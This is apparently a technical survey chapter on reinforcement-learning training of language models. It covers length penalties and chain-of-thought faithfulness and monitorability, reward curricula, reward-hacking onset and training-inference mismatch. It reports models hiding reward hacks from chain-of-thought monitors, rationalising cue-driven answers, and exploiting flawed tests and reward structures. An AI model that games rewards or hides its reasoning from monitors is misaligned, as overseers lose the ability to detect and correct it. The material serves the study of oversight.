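Adding up step scores can make a model pad its reasoning, but developers more often want shorter reasoning, because long chains of thought take a lot of compute to generate. The reference objective rewards a correct answer however long the reasoning is. The edited objective also penalizes length, so the model learns to solve problems in fewer tokens.

Penalizing long reasoning could weaken oversight. Developers read a model's chain of thought, or have software read it, to catch cheating and other unwanted behaviour. A model trained to be brief might leave out the sentence that gives the reason for its answer. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists length penalties among several reasons to expect that chains of thought will become harder to monitor.

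### Why long reasoning is expensive

A language model writes one token at a time and runs its network once for each. A rule of thumb is that each token takes two operations per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs 0.8 trillion operations for a 50-token response and 32 trillion for a 2,000-token one. The actual gap is wider because the network also compares each new token with all the earlier ones, and that work roughly quadruples when the text doubles in length. The stored results for earlier tokens also take up memory, so a chip can handle fewer long responses at once.

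Long reasoning adds compute to training by lengthening the rollouts, which usually take most of the compute in reinforcement learning. After release, it adds compute to every question a user asks, so a length penalty keeps saving compute for as long as people use the model.

A reward based only on the final answer does not limit the length of a model's reasoning. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that a correct answer earns the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000. If rechecking its work makes a model even slightly more likely to be right, training favours rechecking, however many extra tokens that takes.

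### Three kinds of length pressure

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compare three widely used methods. ThinkPrune sets a hard limit of $L$ tokens and cuts off any rollout that goes past it. The checker then grades what is left:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}(\text{clip}(y, L))]$$

Here $y$ is the rollout, clip removes everything after the first $L$ tokens, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A rollout that already fits within the limit gets no extra reward for being shorter.

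L1 draws a random target length $b$ for each problem and adds it to the prompt ("Think for $b$ tokens"). The reward falls as the rollout's length $|y|$ moves away from the target in either direction:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}(y)] - \alpha\,\big|\,b - |y|\,\big|$$

After training, users can set the target themselves.

The third method comes from Kimi k1.5, a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It compares each rollout with the others for the same problem. If the shortest has $n_{min}$ tokens and the longest $n_{max}$, rollout $i$ gets a length score

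$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{|y_i| - n_{min}}{n_{max} - n_{min}}$$

which runs from 0.5 for the shortest to −0.5 for the longest. The reward is

$$r_i = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}(y_i)] + \beta\,\ell_i, \qquad \ell_i = \begin{cases}\lambda_i & \text{if correct}\\ \min(0, \lambda_i) & \text{if wrong}\end{cases}$$

A wrong answer can lose reward for being long but never gains reward for being short, since that would let a model earn a bonus by giving up quickly.

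The table shows the three rewards for five rollouts on one problem. The calculations assume a ThinkPrune limit of 4,000 tokens, an L1 target of 2,000 tokens with $\alpha = 0.0001$, and $\beta = 0.5$ for Kimi.

| Rollout | ThinkPrune | L1 | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0.9 | 1.25 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Correct, 5,000 tokens | 0 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
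| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | 0 | −0.2 | −0.125 |

ThinkPrune rewards the 1,000-token and 3,000-token solutions equally and gives the 5,000-token one no reward because its answer comes after the cutoff. Kimi's reward has no set length at which it stops favouring shorter solutions, because one rollout in the group is always the shortest. The pressure to shorten continues until it starts to reduce the number of correct answers. If training uses GRPO and every rollout in a group is correct, even a small length reward has its full effect, as a small formatting bonus does when every rollout is wrong.

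The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a length penalty whose weight adjusts to the model's current accuracy. Another variant, Light-R1, caps the bonus for short correct answers to prevent "length collapse" early in training. Penalizing only correct answers also seems to make training more stable, although *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* calls the reason an open question.

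### Shorter reasoning and accuracy

Shortening a model's chain of thought doesn't always make its answers worse. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used the simplest penalty, truncation, and cut output length by more than 70% while exceeding the accuracy of all earlier baselines. They attribute the accuracy losses in previous work to poor reinforcement learning rather than crude penalties. Their recipe includes normalizing rewards over the whole batch instead of scaling them by the spread within each small group.

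Shortening a model's reasoning can sometimes improve its accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compares several length-control methods on mathematics and programming and finds that the accuracy of a single attempt peaks at an intermediate length. But the model's most common answer over repeated attempts kept improving with length, even where single-attempt accuracy levelled off or fell. This can happen if longer reasoning makes the answers more varied. If a model is right 45% of the time and its errors are spread over dozens of wrong answers, its most common answer is the right one, but a user who asks once will more often get a wrong one.

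Accuracy on mathematics says little about oversight, though. For that, researchers have to test the reasoning itself.

### Measuring faithfulness and monitorability

Reasoning is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Researchers can't observe that process directly, so Lewis-Lim and colleagues measure how well the reasoning predicts the model's answers to related questions. An observer, which is another language model, sees a question and the answer the model gave. It then guesses the model's answer to a similar question, once without the original chain of thought and once with it. The faithfulness score is the share of the possible improvement that the chain of thought provides:

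$$F = \frac{a_{cot} - a_{no}}{1 - a_{no}}$$

Here $a_{cot}$ and $a_{no}$ are the observers' accuracy with and without the reasoning. For the original Qwen3-8B, three observer models guessed correctly 68.30% of the time without the reasoning and 77.76% with it. The gain is 9.46 points out of a possible 31.70, which gives a score of 29.8%.

The questions came from seven datasets. In six, the model predicts something about a person, such as whether a patient has diabetes, from a short description. In the seventh, it chooses which group a self-driving car should spare. The related questions are similar real cases, such as a second patient who differs only in genetic risk.

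This score has a ceiling when the model answers inconsistently. If it answers A to a question 60% of the time, no observer can predict its answer more than 60% of the time. To find this ceiling, the team sampled ten answers to each related question and calculated the score of an ideal observer that always guesses the most common one.

Monitorability is whether a reader of the chain of thought can tell what influenced a particular answer. The researchers add a cue to the prompt that favours one answer, and a monitor (here DeepSeek-V4-Flash) reads only the reasoning and judges whether the cue influenced the answer. But the model would sometimes have given the favoured answer without the cue. If the cue raises the frequency of that answer from 20% to 50%, then at least 30 of every 50 favoured answers, or 60%, are due to the cue, and a good monitor should flag at least that share.

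The measure, which Guan and colleagues devised, is

$$M = \min\left(1, \frac{h}{R}\right) \times \sqrt{s_0\, s_1}$$

where $R$ is that minimum share and $h$ is the share of favoured answers that the monitor flags. The other two terms penalize false alarms. The monitor should clear responses to prompts without the cue ($s_0$) and responses that resisted it ($s_1$). If it flags 48% of favoured answers and clears 95% and 90% of the other two groups, the score is $0.48/0.60 \times \sqrt{0.95 \times 0.90} = 0.74$. A monitor that flags everything, or nothing, scores zero.

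### Less consistent answers

Lewis-Lim and colleagues applied the three kinds of pressure to three open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3 7B Think, using 2,223 competition mathematics problems. They tested each L1 model with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, so the nine trained models produced 15 sets of results. The table gives the faithfulness scores.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo 3 7B |
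|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.8% | 32.7% | 38.4% |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6% | 29.0% | 38.5% |
| Kimi | 33.1% | 23.0% | 29.7% |
| L1, 512 tokens | 30.6% | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.3% |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 25.3% | 26.4% | 20.3% |

Faithfulness was significantly lower in 11 of the 15 settings. It fell most in Olmo with L1, which shortened the model's reasoning by about 70% and nearly halved its score. But ThinkPrune shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 42% and Olmo's by 29% with no loss of faithfulness. Kimi's reward shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its faithfulness score by more than three points.

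Reasoning length is a poor guide to how much faithfulness a model loses. Qwen3-8B trained with Kimi's reward wrote only about 350 tokens and became more faithful, while Olmo trained with a 3,000-token target wrote nearly three times as much and its faithfulness fell 18 points. Across the 15 settings, changes in faithfulness correlated at 0.46 with changes in length and at 0.87 with changes in how consistently the model answered.

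The trained models became harder to predict mostly because their answers varied more. Where faithfulness fell, consistency fell by one to nine percentage points, which lowered the ideal observer's score by as much as 26 points. In eight of the 11 settings, this drop in the ideal observer's score accounts for more than half of the fall in faithfulness. The main exceptions are Qwen3-4B with the two shorter L1 targets, where it accounts for only about a quarter.

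When predicting diabetes, for example, the original Olmo model answered "yes" for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and "no" for 99% of the rest, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. With L1 and a 1,000-token target, it answered "yes" in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic levels, about half of those for prediabetic patients and a quarter of those for patients with normal levels. It still described prediabetic glucose as the main risk in its reasoning, but its answers no longer reliably followed that rule. Consistency on this dataset fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and faithfulness from 76.7% to 11.8%.

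On other datasets, faithfulness rose instead. L1 raised Qwen3-4B's faithfulness by about 20 points on predicting whether bank customers would respond to marketing. The original model had been erratic on this task, and L1 increased its consistency from 74.7% to between 83% and 85%.

The reasoning itself also lost some information. When the related question changed the model's answer, reading the original models' reasoning lowered observers' accuracy by two to three points. Training lowered it by a further three to eight points in ten of the 15 settings. In one case from the original Olmo, two patients differed only in genetic risk, and the model answered "no" for the lower risk and "yes" for the higher. Its reasoning about the lower-risk patient dismissed genetic risk and gave glucose as the deciding factor. All three observers who read this reasoning predicted "no" for the other patient,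 while all three who hadn't read it predicted "yes".

Most of the measured loss therefore reflects lower reliability rather than concealment, though a developer who uses the chain of thought to anticipate a model's decisions is still worse off. It is less certain that length pressure caused the loss, because the team compared the trained models only with the originals, not with models given the same reinforcement learning without length pressure. Training on competition mathematics might by itself make a model less reliable on medical records. The Olmo results suggest this isn't the whole explanation, since ThinkPrune used the same problems and left the score unchanged.

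### Flattery stays visible, medical cues less so

To test monitorability, Lewis-Lim and colleagues first looked at sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model helped a user with a decision, and the prompt revealed the user's views, either in a short profile or in material such as emails and browsing history. For example, a user might ask whether clean-energy tax credits are sound policy, and their browsing history might show which party they favour.

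Shortening the reasoning hardly affected the monitor's ability to detect this influence. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. The shortest chains of thought still opened by summarizing the user's profile and relating the answer to it. The models didn't become more sycophantic. The cue's effect on their answers stayed within 0.03 of the original in 22 of 26 comparisons and shrank in the other four.

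The second test used 150 medical exam questions. An added sentence claimed that most colleagues believed a wrong answer, or that doctors gave it most often. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less in monitorability, but all three models trained with L1's 512-token target lost more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B, for instance, fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

One question described a teenager with rigid muscles and a high fever after surgery, for whom the right drug is dantrolene. The cue named cyproheptadine instead, and both the original Qwen3-8B and the L1 version with the 512-token target chose it. The original gave the cue as its reason, while the L1 version argued for the drug on clinical grounds. Overall, the monitor classified this L1 model as ignoring the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the answer the cue favoured, compared with 6% for the original. For Qwen3-4B, responses that mentioned the cue but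 presented it as confirming a conclusion reached on clinical grounds rose from 11% to 37%.

The loss correlated at 0.68 with how far training had compressed a model's reasoning relative to its usual length. A lack of space doesn't explain the loss well, because Olmo with the 512-token target wrote longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B with ThinkPrune, yet scored 0.49 against Qwen's 0.83.

Some of the same models also followed the medical cues more often. With the 512-token target, the claim about colleagues raised the frequency of the wrong answer by 0.31 in Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.21 in the original. For Olmo with Kimi's reward, the effect of the claim about doctors rose from 0.25 to 0.39. A developer could therefore get a model that is easier to mislead and, under heavy compression, harder to catch being misled. This comes close to an introduced behaviour, but without the missing control, it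 is unclear how much of it ordinary reinforcement learning would have produced.

### When brevity conflicts with the task

Another group of researchers proposed a way to predict which rewards will make reasoning less readable. They separate the reward for the output from any reward for the reasoning text, and ask whether a truthful chain of thought could earn both rewards.

The reward for the reasoning text and the reward for the output are aligned if earning the text reward also helps the model reach a good output. Accurately scoring sound steps should have this effect. The rewards are orthogonal if the text reward leaves the model free to describe what it is doing. For example, a model rewarded for writing in capital letters can state a plan to cheat as easily as it could in lower case. The rewards are in conflict if describing the computation that produces a good output would lose the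 model text reward.

A length penalty can be orthogonal to readable reasoning or in conflict with it, depending on how tight the penalty is. Suppose a model has to track which side of a coin faces up through 20 flips, and a full sentence for each flip takes ten tokens. A limit of 300 tokens leaves room for all 20 sentences. A limit of 40 leaves two tokens per flip, so the model has to use a private shorthand or do the tracking without writing it down. When researchers trained a model on a coin task under a strict length penalty, it abbreviated so heavily that a reader could no longer be sure what it was reasoning about. Monitorability fell under rewards they had classed as conflicting and stayed high under the others. The conflicting rewards were also harder to train on, so a mild penalty might never produce the effect.

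Pressure on the content of the reasoning is more likely to cause such a conflict. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that put such pressure on the chain of thought. In that run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% rarer, while the share of hacks carried out silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

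This account explains the sycophancy results well, because a model can acknowledge a user's politics in one sentence and still fit within a tight limit. It explains the medical results less well, because naming a cue also takes only one sentence there, yet the models with the shortest reasoning were not always the ones that left it out.

A model can also satisfy a length penalty without reasoning any less. Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, but the models learned to exploit it by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese is written without spaces, so a program that splits text at spaces would count a whole sentence as one word. If the models were exploiting this, counting tokens instead would mostly prevent it.

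### A control run without the penalty

A separate team ran the control that Lewis-Lim and colleagues lacked. They trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics with a length penalty, and repeated the training with the penalty's weight set to zero. Their reward was

$$r = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z))$$

Here $z$ is how many standard deviations a rollout's length lies above the average for correct rollouts, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a correct rollout gets a reward of 0.80 if its length is average, 0.89 if it is one standard deviation shorter, and 0.71 if it is one standard deviation longer. Incorrect rollouts get a reward of 0 regardless of length.

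To test faithfulness, the researchers put hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. They counted a response as faithful if the model wrote in its reasoning that the answer depended on the hint. Faithful responses became more common as the penalty grew stronger, even among responses of the same length. At the strongest setting, the shift to shorter responses explained about two fifths of the increase, and the researchers have no convincing explanation for the rest.

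The penalty may have had side effects. The original Qwen3-4B found the one spelling mistake in a long text in 94% of attempts, by checking it word by word. After training with the penalty, it succeeded in 84%. In half of its failures, it had checked the text paragraph by paragraph and found no mistakes. Instructing it to work step by step restored the word-by-word method. The comparison was with the original model, so the extra training might have caused the change even without the penalty.

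In a programming test, models had to move one function out of a block of code and return all the code. On two of the tasks, the most heavily compressed model often stopped copying soon after the edited part, and nothing in its reasoning indicated that it would. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later part also needed editing, its performance recovered. The model was skipping unchanged code, which is still a problem for anyone who needs the complete file.

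On requests involving fraud and deception, three length-penalized models gave more short, flat refusals and fewer refusals with an explanation than their controls, but the total number of refusals changed little. In 100 ordinary conversations, the team found no clear difference from the control in invented facts, confusion or rudeness. They concluded that none of the side effects was critically bad, though all the models were small.

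### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what "faithful" means. The hint test measures whether a model acknowledges one influence on one answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' score measures whether the reasoning predicts the model's other answers, so it falls when the model becomes erratic, even if every chain of thought discloses what influenced the answer. A length penalty could raise one score and lower the other in the same model.

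Even two versions of the hint test can give conflicting results. An earlier study searched the reasoning for words such as "professor" and reported that length penalties made models less faithful. The team with the control run re-examined those models and counted a response as faithful only if it said the answer depended on the hint. By that measure, faithfulness rose with the penalty. The keyword search also counts responses that mention the professor but claim to have reasoned independently, which the stricter test excludes.

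The amount of compression matters but can't fully explain the results. The team with the control run cut outputs to about 15% of their original length, and its models still acknowledged hints more often, whereas L1 reduced acknowledgement of medical cues with milder compression. The penalties also differed. L1 states a target length in the prompt and deducts reward for missing it, whether or not the answer is right. The other team applied its penalty only to correct answers and set no target.

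The choice of control can also change the measured effect of a length penalty. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), reinforcement learning with no explicit length penalty, but with responses capped at 4,096 tokens, shortened the reasoning and generally kept or improved accuracy. Adding a penalty shortened it further. Comparing the final model with the original would attribute both reductions to the penalty. But the capped run is also a flawed control, because a cap that cuts off long rollouts before they reach an answer in effect penalizes length, as ThinkPrune does. Comparing against it would make the added penalty look more harmless than it is.

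## Ordering tasks and rewards from easy to hard

A length penalty usually applies throughout training, but developers can also change the objective during a run. A task curriculum changes which tasks the model practises at each stage, such as short arithmetic problems before long ones, but keeps the reward for a correct answer the same. A reward curriculum keeps the tasks the same but changes what earns reward. For example, a robot might at first earn reward only for reaching its destination, and later also for saving energy. The reference objective uses the full set of tasks or rewards from the first step.

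### Why the order can matter

Easy tasks speed up learning because GRPO provides no training signal when every rollout in a group fails. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 200 attempts, so that only 8% of groups of 16 rollouts contain a success. If practice on easier problems raises that rate to 1 in 10, 81% of groups contain one.

A reward curriculum helps when a secondary reward is easier to collect than the main one. For example, a robot arm's reward might give equal weight to doing its task and moving gently.

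| Behaviour | Task reward | Gentleness reward | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Clumsy attempt | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Skilled performance | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

When a robot arm is rewarded for both doing a task and being gentle, skilled performance earns the most reward. But an arm that starts out standing still loses reward whenever it makes a clumsy attempt, so it may never become skilled. If the developer rewards only the task at first, every improvement increases the arm's reward. The developer can add the gentleness reward later, because by then the arm would lose reward by standing still.

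Ordering tasks from easy to hard works only if the skill learned in the first stage survives the second, and a bad habit could survive in the same way. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own training data, so if an early stage makes an action very rare, the policy will seldom try it in later stages, and those stages can seldom reward it.

### Easy problems first

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with GRPO on problems sorted by difficulty. One test was Blocksworld, where the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. The table shows accuracy at each level of difficulty. With fixed stages, the model finishes training on one level before it starts the next. The gradual schedule shifts the mix of training problems towards harder ones.

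| Model and training | Trivial | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, hard problems only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 1.5B, all levels mixed | 98% | 100% | 83.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, fixed stages | 46% | 100% | 45.2% | 5.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, gradual schedule | 98% | 100% | 95.3% | 32.9% |
| Llama 3B, all levels mixed | 100% | 100% | 94.1% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3B, fixed stages | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
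| Llama 3B, gradual schedule | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 44.1% |

Easy problems were necessary here, but training on each difficulty level in a separate stage did worse than mixing all the levels together. Llama finished with a perfect score on trivial problems and zero on the rest, even though the later stages had trained it on harder ones. Parashar and colleagues warn that a model can overfit to trivial tasks by settling on simplistic patterns or short answers. If Llama did this, all its attempts at the next level probably failed, which would have left GRPO with no training signal. With the same fixed stages, Qwen instead lost about half of its accuracy on trivial problems.

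The gradual schedule's lead over mixing is less certain than it appears in the table, because the researchers tried three settings and reported the best one for each task. With the other two settings, Qwen solved 10.5% and 2.0% of the hard Blocksworld problems, fewer than with mixing. A developer who has to search for the right schedule may use more compute on the search than the schedule saves.

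The paper also proves that a curriculum can need fewer samples than training directly on the hardest task. In its example with three stages, the last stage needs some number of samples $M$, and each earlier stage needs about half as many as the one after it:

$$M\,(1 + 0.51 + 0.26) = 1.77\,M$$

The proof assumes that direct training needs $1.8M$, so the saving is under 2%. The size of the saving depends almost entirely on the 1.8.

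Other controlled comparisons have mostly found small or inconsistent effects. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on arithmetic and logic puzzles whose difficulty they could set exactly. They compared random order with easy-first, hard-first and mixed-range schedules, using the same number of updates for each. No schedule had a consistent advantage in accuracy, and response lengths were similar. On arithmetic problems with 11 or more steps, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 3% before training, 27% after training in random order and 28% after training in easy-first order. These are final scores, and Mordig and colleagues note that a curriculum might still affect how fast a model learns, which is the main reason to use one.

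Two further studies differ on which order is best. *SLR* (2025) found that easy-first order worked slightly better than random or hard-first order on logic problems. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) found that easy-first order worked better for stronger models on simpler mathematics tasks, while hard-first order often worked better for weaker models or harder tasks.

In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), models did best on whatever they had practised last. Those trained on easy problems first did better on hard ones, and those trained in the reverse order did better on easy ones. Mixing the problems uniformly gave better overall results than either order. This suggests that forgetting can be a bigger problem than the persistence of early habits.

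The results may disagree partly because the models differed in how much they could do at the start. Before training, Qwen solved 4% of trivial Blocksworld problems and none of the others, whereas most of Mordig and colleagues' models could already solve many of their training problems. A random mixture also contains easy problems, so it provides some early successes without a planned order.

### When cheating takes over

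Task order can also affect how soon a model starts to cheat. For *SimHack* (October 2026), Deng, Bie and Ponomareva collected 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems with flawed tests. A rollout could earn full reward by solving the problem or by exploiting the flaw, and separate checks showed which it had done. The researchers define the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts cheat.

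The researchers trained models on the same problems in eight different orders. Four were baselines: random order, easy problems first, and the problems most prone to cheating either first or last. They designed the other four by hand and selected them with a simulator that predicts how often a model will solve each problem, cheat on it or fail as training proceeds. They had trained the simulator on ten runs of a smaller model. In real training, cheating took over 96.6% later on average with the selected orders than with the baselines. The share of honest, correct solutions before that point was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

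Easy-first training reached onset earlier than many of the alternatives. But the simulator had selected four of the seven alternatives for their late onset, so this is weaker evidence against easy-first order than a comparison with random order alone would be.

Deng and colleagues suggest that training on easy problems first leaves the hard ones until late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the cheating ones. GRPO's formula shows how this could work. Suppose one of 16 rollouts cheats and earns 1, and the other 15 fail and earn 0. The cheating rollout's advantage is +3.87. If seven of the others solve the problem honestly, its advantage falls to +1.00, and each honest solution gets the same advantage. A rare cheat therefore has the most influence on problems the model can't yet solve, as a small formatting bonus does.

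Every run contained the flaw, so the order of the problems affected when cheating took over, not whether it was possible. Delaying the cheating helps a developer who stops training in time, but it can still take over if the run continues. The comparison isolates the effect of order well because the problems and the flaw were the same.

Order was one of several influences on the timing of onset. More rollouts per problem made onset earlier, presumably because a rare cheat was more likely to occur and earn reward. A model that cheated more before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner.

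Simulation reduces the compute needed to choose an order once there are more than about three candidates. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, and one run of the larger model took about 49. Across eight new training set-ups, the simulator's prediction of the typical onset was off by 11.3% on average.

### Rewarding the task before the manner

With rewards, putting the easy part first can reduce reward hacking. Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, trained simulated robots on a task reward combined with secondary rewards for qualities such as smooth movement and low effort:

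$$r = (1 - w)\,r_{task} + w\,r_{secondary}$$

In the first stage, $w$ is zero. Once the task reward stops improving, $w$ rises gradually to its target. The control runs used the target weight from the start.

| Environment | Measure | Full reward from the start | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Mobile robot | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Standard control tasks | Task reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
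| Standard control tasks | Full reward | 0.637 | 0.690 |

In the bottom row, the two-stage robots did better even on the reference objective. The control robots sometimes collected the secondary rewards without learning the task, like the arm that stands still. On the task of spinning an object with a finger, they learned nothing, while the two-stage robots became nearly perfect. Here the reference objective caused the unwanted behaviour, and the edited one mostly removed it.

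The method has limits. When the secondary rewards had a weight of 0.75, almost no robot arm succeeded with either method. On the mobile robot, one of the two learning algorithms earned slightly less total reward with two stages than without. The main comparison used three runs per setting. The timing of the switch hardly mattered, provided the first stage was long enough for the robot to learn the task.

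An earlier study of simulated trucks found almost no benefit from a reward curriculum. In *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2024) first trained a truck to avoid crashes and keep the driver's paid time short. They then added the cost of energy, and finally a reward for reaching the destination. With this curriculum, the truck reached its destination in 73.50% of attempts, compared with 73.25% when it trained on the full reward from the start. The order may partly explain this, since the main task came last, whereas Freitag and colleagues put it first.

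The truck study also shows why a control is necessary. In a version that didn't adjust costs for distance travelled, the truck's average speed fell from 11.4 to 3.8 metres per second when the second stage added energy costs, then to 3.0 when the reward for arriving was added. A truck trained on the full reward from the start averaged only 2.1 metres per second, so the reward itself encouraged slow driving. Without that comparison, the low speed could have been mistaken for a lasting effect of the second stage. Correcting the reward mattered far more than the order of training. When Pathare and colleagues divided the time and energy costs by the distance travelled, success rose from 7.15% to 73.50% with the curriculum and from 2.50% to 73.25% without it.

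### A robot arm and three cubes

A curriculum can also create opportunities for reward hacking, especially if it changes the time limit along with the reward. In *Achieving Goals using Reward Shaping and Curriculum Learning*, Anca, Thomas and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot arm to stack three cubes. The first stage rewarded the arm for placing one cube, the next for two and the last for all three. The arm advanced to the next stage when it succeeded 90% of the time.

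| Training method | Final success | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward from the start | 0% | 30 billion | 45 hours |
| Stages, same cube always first | 0% | 30 billion | 28 hours |
| Staggered reward, no stages | 81% | 30 billion | 31 hours |
| Stages, first cube chosen at random | 90% | 21.5 billion | 20 hours |

When the same cube always came first, the arm learned to handle only that cube, and at the second stage it could no longer place even that one. Choosing the order at random for each attempt fixed this, because the arm practised with all three cubes from the beginning. The staggered reward rewarded placing the cubes in turn but ended an attempt only when all three were in place. Because it always used the same cube order, comparing it with the best curriculum doesn't isolate the effect of staggering the reward.

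The reward hacking appeared when Anca and colleagues also lengthened the attempts at each stage, allowing 50 steps per cube. In one case, the arm collected all three one-time bonuses with a single cube, because nothing required it to use a different cube for each.

In the other case, the arm placed the first cube correctly and then pushed it aside with the second. Finishing the stack would have ended the attempt and started a new one, where the cubes would be far from their targets and the distance penalties large. The training software added up rewards over a fixed number of steps, which could include the start of the next attempt, so the arm received more reward by not finishing. A larger bonus for finishing made the arm more likely to complete the stack, but if the bonus was too large, the arm threw the cubes towards their targets without building a tower.

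The researchers link both exploits to the changing time limit but don't report how often either occurred, so the cases show only that such exploits are possible. Lengthening the attempts didn't save time either. With two cubes and 3 billion steps of training, the arm reached 90% success with a constant limit of 100 steps and 67% when the limit grew from 50 to 100. This is probably because raising the limit changes how much reward the arm can expect from each position, so the arm has to relearn those estimates before it can make progress.

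### Whether early learning persists

Freitag and colleagues tested what their robots carried over from the first stage by erasing either the network's parameters or its stored experience at the switch. Erasing the parameters disrupted training, but the robots soon recovered and finished about as well as before. This test covered only two tasks, with two runs each.

Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, got a different result with an earlier version of the method, which succeeded mainly because of the parameters from the first stage. The results may differ because the 2024 version introduced the full reward all at once, while the 2026 test phased it in over 200,000 steps. The slower change gave a network whose parameters had been erased time to relearn the task while the secondary rewards were still small.

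Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied whether early learning interferes with later learning in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They first trained a small network on handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then used GRPO to reward correct labels. The more uneven the mix of digits in the first stage, the longer the network took to learn the rare ones. Training on mostly rare digits helped at first, but the network gradually forgot the common ones. During GRPO, the share of images that the pretrained network could label correctly within several attempts shrank. This did not happen in a control network that started GRPO with random parameters.

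Nguyen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a mixture of easy and hard problems mainly improved language models on problems they already handled well. Training on hard problems did more to extend what the models could solve, but long training on them caused forgetting. A linear approximation around the models' starting parameters also closely predicted their behaviour, which suggests that reinforcement learning had changed their internal representations little.

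A model can get stuck even without a planned curriculum. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) tested an extreme case in which overfitting to the first batch of data impaired a language model's later learning. Such a model generates worse rollouts, which are then used to train it. The paper proposes resetting the model periodically during training.

These experiments measure skill. The clearest test of whether a curriculum can leave a model with bad conduct as well as gaps in its abilities, which none of them ran, would be to teach a model an unwanted behaviour in an early stage, such as cheating on tests, then train it on the final objective and check whether it still behaves that way more than a model trained only on that objective.

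Model size may also matter. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on one kind of text and then on another. Substantial training on the first kind could impair learning of the second, but this effect was weaker in larger models. Larger models seemed to use a more separate set of internal units for the new text, while smaller models had to reuse the units that the first text had shaped most.

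## Generating training attempts with faster, less exact software

Language-model reinforcement learning usually uses one program, the generator, to produce rollouts and another, the trainer, to compute updates. Both load the same parameters, but they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. As a result, the rollouts come from a slightly different policy than the one being updated, although the reference objective assumes the two are the same. This problem is known as training-inference mismatch.

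Developers accept the mismatch because generation takes up most of the training time. If generation takes 80% of each training step, making it 1.4 times as fast makes the whole step about 1.3 times as fast.

### Where the probabilities diverge

Part of the mismatch comes from rounding. In BF16, the usual 16-bit number format for training, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. If a program adds 0.003 to 1 twice and rounds after each addition, it gets 1 both times, because 1.003 is closer to 1 than to 1.0078. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.006, which rounds to 1.0078. The generator and trainer add numbers in different orders, so they can get different results even with identical parameters.

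Two common ways to speed up generation widen the gap between the generator and the trainer. Quantization stores numbers in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which makes them faster to process but less precise. Asynchronous training lets the generator keep generating attempts with outdated parameters while the trainer computes new ones, so neither program has to wait for the other.

In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny numerical difference can also change which experts the router picks. In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two programs' outputs token by token. Most differences were tiny, but the mixture-of-experts model also had some very large ones, which grew as the programs picked different experts in more layers.

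Small differences compound over an attempt, because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the trainer gives every token a probability 0.1% higher than the generator does, then over 2,000 tokens the whole attempt's probability differs by a factor of

$$1.001^{2000} \approx 7.4$$

If the 0.1% differences were randomly positive or negative, they would mostly cancel, and the total would typically be off by only about 5%.

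### The objective nobody wrote down

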